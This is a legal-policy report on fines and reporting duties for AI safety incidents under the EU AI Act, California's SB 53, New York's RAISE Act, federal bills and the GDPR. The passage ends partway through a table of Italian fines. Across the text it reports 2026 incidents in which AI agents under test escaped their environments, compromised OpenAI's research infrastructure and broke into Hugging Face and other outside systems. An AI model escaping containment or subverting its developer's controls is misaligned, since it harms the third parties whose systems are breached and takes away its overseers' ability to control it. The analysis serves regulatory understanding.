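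The first formal step is usually a request for information under Article 91. According to a briefing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for bad answers. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure for evaluations, lets the European Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators looked at. It may appoint outside experts, and must consider whether they have had contracts with the company in the previous 12 months.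 Australia's parliamentary committee has recommended similar powers. In a case about a late report, though, the useful evidence would be staff messages and incident logs, which the Commission would have to obtain through a request for information.

The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including a ban on making a model available in the EU, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It also needs a finding of infringement, but only a prima facie one, meaning one that looks sound on first examination. A report that arrives a week late would rarely create a risk that serious, but a company's refusal to explain how its agents were getting into hospital computer systems might.

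The road to a fine then has these stages:

1. The Commission opens proceedings. It can request information and evaluate models before this point, so the opening marks an intention to consider a fine more than the start of an investigation.
2. It sends the company preliminary findings. Only then can the company's outside lawyers and experts ask to see the Commission's file.
3. The company has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can request an extension, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.
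4. The Commission either imposes a fine or closes the case by a formal decision. It can reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete or misleading information.
5. The company can go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

An appeal is risky for the company, at least on paper, because it could lead to a higher fine. The Commission has no deadline for moving from one stage to the next, and the 21 days are only the minimum time the company gets to reply.

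### The five-year limit

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues or recurs, from the day it stops. The period restarts each time the Commission requests information or access to a model, invites the company to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. The Commission must still act within ten years in total, not counting any time its decision is before the Court.

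Suppose a company should have reported an incident by 1 September 2026 but reports it on 1 October. If the delay counts as continuing conduct, the five-year limitation period ends on 1 October 2031. A request for information on 1 March 2030 would restart the period, which would then end on 1 March 2035. Another request in 2034 would restart it again, but the ten-year ceiling would end it on 1 October 2036 unless court proceedings had suspended it.

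A company that never reports may not benefit from the time limit, because its failure to report may be continuing. This gives a company that has missed its deadline a reason to report late. However, the Code requires signatories to keep their records of an incident for at least five years, which is half the time the Commission may have. If nobody asks for the records until the sixth year, those that would show whether the company reported late may be gone.

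### The size of the fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the maximum fine as the higher of €15 million and 3 percent of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. If *T* is that turnover in euros, the formula is:

maximum fine = max(15,000,000, 0.03 × *T*)

The maximum fine is €15 million when turnover *T* is €500 million or less (€15 million divided by 0.03), and 3% of *T* when turnover is higher.

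| Worldwide turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million | 5 percent |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3 percent |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3 percent |

The rule is therefore proportionally harsher on small developers than on large ones. The article also does not specify which event the "preceding" year precedes. In EU competition law it is the decision, and if the same holds here, a slow investigation of a fast-growing company would raise the maximum fine. The fines of up to 7 percent of turnover mentioned in some press coverage apply to the Act's prohibited practices, such as manipulative systems, and not to a model provider's failure to report.

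The Commission must also find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company that knew of an incident but delayed its report until its lawyers finished a memo would have trouble denying that it was at least negligent. If the company missed the incident despite good monitoring, it would have a real defence.

How close a fine would come to the maximum is hard to predict because there are no earlier decisions to compare. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate. If the company with €20 billion in turnover reports three days late, and nobody could have done anything useful in that time, a fine near €600 million would be difficult to defend in court. If it conceals the theft of its model weights for a year while somebody uses them, the duration and the consequences would both support a much larger fine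 than in the first case.

The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account, but Article 101 does not specify whether they should lower or raise the fine. The natural reading is that signing counts in a company's favour. But signing also makes negligence easier to show, because the company knew exactly which deadline it had promised to meet.

A company can be fined separately, up to the same maximum, for failing to answer a request for information or for giving a false or incomplete answer. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million for its answers alone. Giving complete answers is hard for a company that is still searching 50 petabytes of records, as OpenAI was in October.

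### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

By early December 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information but had not opened proceedings against either. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open them as early as that month, although the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no further step.

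Press reports disagree about when the Commission sent its requests. The Mondaq briefing dates the first ones to 29 August, a Saturday, so they may have been sent a little earlier. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic report of 11 October, also gives late August and says the Commission was already reviewing the replies, but it links the figure of 30 companies to safety rather than training data. Bloomberg reports that the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

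There were most likely two rounds of questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the general questions publicly on 9 and 14 October. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), they included whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. The October questions that Bloomberg describes are more specific and cover the details of the breaches and whether these affected any organisation based in the EU. But Bloomberg's sources may instead have been thinking of the month in which the requests became public.

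Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the connection with the two companies on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that the companies had first volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The Commission's scientific advisers had also warned Virkkunen that many incidents might be going unreported.

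The Commission may charge the two companies with something other than late reporting. Its officials told Reuters on 31 July that both companies had informed them of the incidents before the public knew, and that they would decide later whether to "follow up more formally". Bloomberg's sources describe a theory that the incidents show the companies failed to assess risk during internal research. That failure would breach Article 55's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the date of the report would matter little.

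A charge of late reporting is still possible. A company can tell officials before the press and still miss the legal deadline, and the Commission has not published what either company told it or exactly when. A charge could also concern the earlier compromise of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which responders found on 5 July. If they knew then that a model was responsible, and the compromise was a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five days would have ended on 10 July, before the Hugging Face intrusion began. Nobody has reported whether OpenAI told the Commission about the compromise at the time.

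Proceedings would also be politically difficult for the EU, because President Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target American companies, and both companies are American.

### The exemption for research and testing

The companies' strongest defence is probably that the Act does not cover what happened. Article 2(8), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had not envisaged agents escaping from a test.

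An anonymous Commission official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "as was the case for Hugging Face". Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why a government would want the power, but it does not show that the Act grants it. Article 2(8) depends on whether the company has released the model, and a break-in is not a release, because nobody at Hugging Face received OpenAI's model as a product. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also states, without any exception for escapes, that research and development before release is not subject to the Act.

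The Commission has better arguments than the one about the virus. One is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent on the public internet is in the real world by any ordinary meaning. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does on purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and OpenAI had meant to keep its models inside one.

The Article 2(8) exemption also ends once a model is on the market. Anthropic could not easily rely on it if the Claude models in its three incidents were already on sale when Anthropic tested them. The same would be true of any already released OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The models' release dates could therefore decide much of the case, and the Commission can simply ask for them.

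The Act may also cover models that a company uses internally before release, or never releases. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, by Pistillo (2025) of the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did. The paper argues that the Act covers internal use unless the company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research, but does not cover testing before any internal use. So if OpenAI's staff were already using the unreleased model for ordinary work, the company might no longer have been exempt when the hacking tests began.

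The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this argument some support. A model can count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. The argument is weaker on location, because the Act defines putting a system into service for the provider's own use as use "in the Union". The Commission would need to show that OpenAI's European staff used the system, not just engineers in San Francisco, or persuade a court that effects in Europe are enough.

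Finally, Article 55 requires providers to address risks that stem from development, and the Code commits its signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life cycle, including before release. Virkkunen has defended the Act in similar terms. These duties are the most natural basis for the charge that Bloomberg's sources describe. But Article 55 binds only providers of models that the Act covers, and the two sides dispute whether it covers a model that never reached the market. The Commission cannot use the Code to settle that dispute, because a voluntary document cannot extend the scope of a law.

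Based on public information, OpenAI has a good defence for its unreleased model, and Anthropic's position depends on which models it was testing. Neither company can easily refuse to answer questions, because both sell other models in the EU and must give the Commission information about how they manage risk.

### Conduct before 2 August 2026

The duty to report already existed when the hacks took place, because providers have had to comply with Article 55 since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that providers "must comply" during the following year, although the Commission could not yet enforce the rules. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness, but this later deadline is unlikely to apply to models that companies were testing in 2026.

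It is unclear whether the Commission can now fine a company for something it did in the year before August 2026, when the Commission could not yet impose fines. The companies would argue that a penalty must be in force when the conduct occurs, a principle that EU courts have also applied to competition fines. The Commission could answer that the legislature published the fine in 2024 and delayed only the power to impose it, so companies knew about it in advance. The implementing regulation lets the Commission look back five years from a decision, but contains no rule on conduct before August 2026. The companies' argument seems stronger, because the legislature deliberately gave providers a year without fines.

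The Commission can avoid much of the problem by basing a fine on the part of a breach that continued after fines became available. For example, a company's test environments may still have been insecure on 3 August, or it may still have had no adequate system for tracking incidents. Follow-up reports may also have been due after that point. If OpenAI's first notice on 20 or 21 July was a report under the Code, its first four-week update was due on 17 or 18 August.

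The replies to the Commission's requests do not raise this difficulty, because OpenAI and Anthropic wrote them after 2 August, whichever account of the dates is correct. A misleading reply would be a new infringement with its own five-year period.

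## Civil penalties in California and New York

A large AI developer that fails to report a critical safety incident in California risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. From 1 January 2027, New York will allow the same penalty for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These maximums are far below the EU's 3 percent of turnover. Both states define a critical safety incident so narrowly that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the definition. By November 2026, OpenAI and California's governor were asking for a broader law.

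### Who must report under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

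Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the Attorney General can seek a penalty only from large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer with $400 million in revenue that conceals a fatal incident breaks the law, but the act provides no fine. The same is true of a start-up that has spent billions on training but sells very little. A developer whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes liable for penalties in January 2028.

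The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can use the same channel, so the office may hear about an incident that a developer has concealed.

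Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The list doesn't include foreign governments, so a report about a break-in at an Australian agency might never reach Australia. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary, but there are so few frontier developers that readers may guess which company was involved.

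Although the act keeps a developer's report confidential, nothing in it stops the Attorney General from suing the developer on the basis of that report.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires a report when any of these happens:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
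- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception does not count.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

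According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill in response to its opponents, limiting several kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. As a result, if a foreign intelligence service steals a developer's model weights, the developer does not have to report the theft to California until someone is hurt.

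### The Hugging Face breach under SB 53

The Hugging Face breach was a cyberattack by models acting without human oversight, which is one of the dangers the act describes. But nobody has reported an injury, or damage close to $1 billion, so the categories for stolen weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control do not apply.

The remaining category, deception of the developer, requires no injury. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits it, describing SB 53 as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have happened. OpenAI's models subverted the developer's controls when they got past the restrictions on their test environment and took over parts of the company's research infrastructure, but the Attorney General would also have to show that they used deception. Escaping through a software flaw does not necessarily involve deception,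 as falsifying logs would.

On the public facts, OpenAI probably did not have to report the incident to California. SB 53 excludes an evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED reported that the exclusion covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack a target. The company could still invoke the exclusion by arguing that a hacking test naturally encourages a model to hack its way out. Even if that argument failed, the state would need to prove that catastrophic risk materially increased, which would probably involve opposing expert witnesses.

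If the deception category did apply, the reportable event would have been the subversion of OpenAI's controls, not the intrusion at Hugging Face, so the deadline might have fallen early. OpenAI's responders found the compromise of an internal service on 5 July. If they knew then that a model had caused it by deceiving the company, the 15 days ended on 20 July, the day before OpenAI told the public anything. If the period began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion at Hugging Face, it ended on 4 August.

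The Attorney General can also seek a penalty on a ground that doesn't depend on the definition. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework, which must cover how it responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces the same $1 million maximum, whether or not anybody was hurt. This ground is less useful against a developer whose framework promises little.

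### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much milder final version on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds and the same four kinds of incident, so the Hugging Face breach would raise the same problems in New York. It differs from California's law mainly in its deadline and penalties.

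| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, for models that they develop or deploy, or that operate, at least partly in New York |
| Liable for a penalty | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
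| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Brings the case | Attorney General | Attorney General |

New York's 72-hour deadline runs from either a reasonable belief or a determination that a reportable incident has occurred, and the act does not specify which prevails. In the earlier example of the haulage firm, the security team confirmed the intrusion on 12 March, and the lawyers decided on 16 March that it met the legal definition. If the incident was reportable, the deadline would be 15 March counting from reasonable belief, or 19 March counting from the determination. The company's report of 18 March would be three days late under the first deadline but on time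 under the second. A court would probably apply the earlier deadline.

New York's new office will also have more power than California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the New York office, name three contacts and pay a share of its running costs. After a hearing, the office can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false. It can also make rules, and the act provides for it to consider further reporting requirements, such as what happened after an incident. The Californian office can make rules about incident reports only to accept federal rules as equivalent.

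### The maximum penalty as a share of revenue

| Annual revenue | $1 million penalty | $3 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million (SB 53's threshold) | 0.2 percent | 0.6 percent |
| $20 billion | 0.005 percent | 0.015 percent |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million roughly every 26 minutes, so a fine of that amount alone gives it little reason to report on time. The lawsuit, publicity and questions from customers probably matter more.

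Neither act defines how to count violations, so the total could be much larger if a court found many. Each act lists failing to report, making a misleading statement and breaking one's own framework as separate grounds for a penalty, so a single incident could produce three violations. A court would also have to decide whether an agent that enters 100 networks has caused one incident or 100. The table gives the possible maximums, assuming that every incident is reportable and that New York's higher rate applies from the second violation onward.

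| Method of counting | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| One unreported incident | $1 million | $1 million |
| One incident, three separate grounds | $3 million | $7 million |
| 100 unreported incidents | $100 million | $298 million |
| One report 30 days late, counted daily | $30 million | $88 million |

The daily count is the least likely, because neither penalty clause mentions days. New York's legislature set a daily rate for missing disclosure statements, so it presumably would have set one here if it had wanted to. The count of 100 is more plausible, because both acts penalise a developer that "fails to report an incident", in the singular. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, though few, if any, of those incidents would meet the current definition. It is also uncertain when New York's higher rate applies, because the act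 doesn't specify whether a "subsequent" violation must follow a court's finding on the first or merely come later.

Both acts require courts to base the penalty on severity, so a company that reports a day late should pay less than one that never reports. Nobody appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 so far. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The incidents of July 2026 partly support this, since the public learned of them from the companies involved and not from the state.

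### Proposals to widen SB 53

OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, while Anthropic supported it, according to SF Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

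OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could defeat a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Such monitoring might have revealed the Medicare breach sooner. But the requirement that confidential information be involved would exclude some incidents that governments want to hear about. It would probably have excluded the agents' takeover of the German wiki, which held no secrets. A duty to monitor also needs a reporting deadline, as OpenAI's conduct that month showed. By 25 August, when Fortune (2026) covered the proposal, OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare breach for about two weeks, but the company had not yet told Australia.

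Governor Gavin Newsom ordered his own review on 18 September, asking state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hacks. He published the resulting recommendations on 18 November, the same week that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. The recommendations would make companies report more kinds of incidents and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors, whom legislators had removed from SB 53 before passing it.

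The broader definition would probably matter more than the shorter deadline, because a 48-hour limit has no effect on an incident that nobody has to report. None of the recommendations that CalMatters lists would raise the $1 million maximum. But according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would gain the power to order a developer to shut down a model at once if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious loss of control, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend the order. For a company that earns billions from a model, a week's shutdown would cost far more than the fine for a late report.

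All of this needs legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on a bill, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Federal bills

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to report when its model breaks into someone else's system. CIRCIA, the federal cyber reporting law, covers attacks on operators of critical infrastructure. In 2026, House members proposed three bills that would require developers to report these break-ins.

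Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. The draft would have set the same reporting deadlines as SB 53, 15 days and 24 hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would also have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

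The draft's freeze on state laws drew heavy opposition. Later that month a Republican congressman, Nathaniel Moran, proposed moving incident reporting into its own bill. He thought this would be more likely to win support from both parties, PYMNTS reports. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records that his AI Incident Reporting Act went to committee on 25 June with no co-sponsor.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident resembles California's but does not require injury. It covers any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any "loss of control" of the model, so the theft of weights would be reportable even if the thief never used them. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify as a loss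 of control, although the bill's definitions do not explain that phrase.

Penalties under the federal bill would also grow with delay. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, enforceable by the US Attorney General and by state attorneys general who opt in. A report 30 days late could therefore cost $30 million, and one a year late $365 million, or about 1.8 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion. Unlike SB 53, the bill would define large developers partly by spending. A company with as little as $50 million in revenue would qualify if it had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, so the definition would cover start-ups that spend billions but have little revenue.

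The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no progress since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would expand incident reporting further. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers, but they won only 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump, who favours light regulation, could also veto any bill that passes.

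### Attempts to override state law

SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts, or displaces, it. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. If Congress passed that version, SB 53's reporting duty and its penalty would probably disappear, and the federal duty would apply instead.

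Earlier attempts aimed at state AI laws more generally:

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | A similar measure in the annual defence bill | It failed |
| December 2025 | An executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened some states' broadband funding | No court had ruled on its theory by late November 2026 |
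| March 2026 | The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress passed no such law |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | It remained a proposal |

Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers his objections to each executive move. None of those moves has removed the duties in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

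Political pressure can stop a state bill before it becomes law. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill with a 15-day reporting duty. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), so no court had to consider whether the White House was right about the law.

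### The case for one national rule

Technology companies argue that a developer should not have to satisfy 50 legislatures. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said on 1 December 2026 that states might define AI products differently and that the costs would fall hardest on small firms. CCIA's economist estimates that federal pre-emption of state AI rules would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035.

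These arguments are weaker for incident reporting than for AI law in general. The estimate covers all state AI laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Few small firms can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. California and New York use the same definition of an incident, so a developer could send the same report to both offices within the 72-hour deadline.

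California and New York each allow their reporting office to accept a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer could then comply with the state law by following the federal one, though New York would still require a copy of the report. Congress could therefore spare companies most of the duplicate reporting by passing a sufficiently strict law, without overriding the state laws.

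The industry has a fair point about divergence. If California moves to 48 hours and broadens its definition, the two laws will no longer match, and engineers trying to contain an intrusion will have to help lawyers compare statutes. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, opposes broad pre-emption but accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A model that hacks strangers over the internet is one such risk. He objects to freezing state law for years while the technology changes, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Butler answers that Congress should match the strongest state protections, so that companies get consistency without the public losing anything.

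Trahan's rewritten bill moves towards Butler's position. It would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place, which is called floor pre-emption. Somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective, and this could be difficult for late reports. Suppose the federal limit were 15 days with a penalty of $1 million per day, and California's were 48 hours with a penalty of $1 million per violation. A company that reported on the tenth day would owe nothing under the federal law and up to $1 million in California. If it reported on the 45th day instead, it could owe $30 million under the federal law but still only $1 million in California.

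## Fines for failing to report personal data breaches

Data protection regulators punished companies, including OpenAI, for reporting breaches late long before there were laws on frontier AI. South Korea fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about $2,800, for late reporting of a ChatGPT leak in March 2023. Italy's regulator fined it €15 million for violations that included failing to report the same leak, but a court in Rome annulled that decision in March 2026. The Korean fine appears to be the only one for late reporting that OpenAI has had to pay.

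### What data protection law covers

Personal data is information about an identifiable person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly every organisation that handles such data, whatever technology it uses. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU. OpenAI argued to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), that the GDPR began to apply to ChatGPT only once Europeans had discovered and started using it. The Garante answered in its decision on the company, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), that OpenAI had offered a free online service to the whole world, including Europeans, from the day the service launched.

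The duty to report falls on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A firm that stores or processes the data on a controller's behalf must tell the controller, which then tells the regulator.

The GDPR's breach-reporting rules fit a leak from ChatGPT much better than a model breaking into someone else's computer. If an agent copies customer records from a shop's server, the shop is the controller and must report the breach. The agent's developer now holds records it had no right to collect, which may violate other parts of the GDPR. But the reporting duty covers data a company was already responsible for, so it does not clearly apply to the developer.

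These laws don't require anyone to report an incident that involves no personal data. A thief could copy a developer's model weights without triggering the duty to report. The duty also wouldn't apply if an AI agent entered a government website without reaching personal data, as OpenAI's apparently did in the Medicare portal.

### The 72-hour rule

Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller to notify the competent authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. The controller need not report if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If it reports after 72 hours, it must explain the delay. It can send the information in stages, so needing more time to complete the account is a weak reason for missing the deadline.

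The maximum fine for breaking Article 33 of the GDPR is €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €400 million, compared with €600 million under the EU AI Act. The same maximum applies to breaking the GDPR's specific duty to secure personal data. However, regulators can also treat poor security as a breach of one of the regulation's basic principles, for which the maximum is 4 percent.

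The European Commission proposed to relax the rule in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Companies would have 96 hours to report a breach instead of 72, and would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. The proposal was still undecided in June 2026, when the law firm ADVANT Nctm discussed the package in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). The 72-hour limit applies unless the EU's legislators adopt the change. The higher threshold would probably affect more cases than the extra day. OpenAI assessed the ChatGPT leak as low risk, so under the proposed rule it could have argued that it did not have to tell any regulator.

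The United Kingdom kept the 72-hour rule when it left the EU, with a maximum fine of £8.7 million or 2 percent of turnover. Australia's Privacy Act imposes two duties. An organisation that suspects a serious breach must assess it promptly and take reasonable steps to finish within 30 days. Once it has reasonable grounds to believe the breach is likely to cause serious harm, it must give the regulator a statement "as soon as practicable". A company can therefore break the law by investigating too slowly, even before the duty to notify arises.

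### South Korea's fine on OpenAI

At 7.50am Pacific time on 20 March 2023, a user told OpenAI that ChatGPT was behaving strangely. A fault had mixed up the queues that return answers to users, so some people could see the titles of strangers' conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. The exposure lasted nine hours. OpenAI fixed the fault the same day and traced it to open-source software that it had not written.

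Korean law then gave companies 24 hours to report. If the 24 hours began with the user's message, the deadline passed on the morning of 21 March, California time. OpenAI notified the Irish regulator on 23 March and the affected users on 24 March. Even if it had sent the same notice to the Korean regulator at the same time as the Irish one, it would have been about two days late.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on its own initiative after OpenAI's public notice and press reports about a leak of users' personal information, according to The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*. The commission found that the leak had affected 687 Korean users, and on 26 July it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won for failing to notify it in time. Asia IP's *South Korea's PIPC imposes administrative sanctions on OpenAI* (2023) reports that the commission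 also recommended that OpenAI prevent further leaks, comply with Korean privacy law and cooperate with future monitoring.

According to The Korea Times, the commission did not hold OpenAI responsible for lax protection of the data, so the entire fine was for lateness. It came to about $4 for each affected user. A fine that small can hardly have influenced OpenAI's later conduct, but the case shows that a regulator can punish a company for reporting an incident late even when it does not blame the company for the incident itself. Korea has since extended the reporting deadline to 72 hours.

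### Italy's €15 million decision

The same leak led to a much larger case against OpenAI in Italy. The Garante learned of the leak from the press and on 30 March 2023 temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. ChatGPT went offline in Italy and returned at the end of April, after OpenAI changed its privacy notices and added age checks. OpenAI was trying to win customers, so a month without service in a large country was probably worse for it than any fine the Garante later imposed for the missed notification.

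The investigation soon went far beyond the leak. The Garante adopted its decision on 2 November 2024 and published it on 20 December. It divided the fine as follows:

| Ground | Fine | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| No documented legal basis for training on personal data, poor privacy information and no age checks | €9,000,000 | 60.0 percent |
| Failure to carry out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered | €5,680,000 | 37.9 percent |
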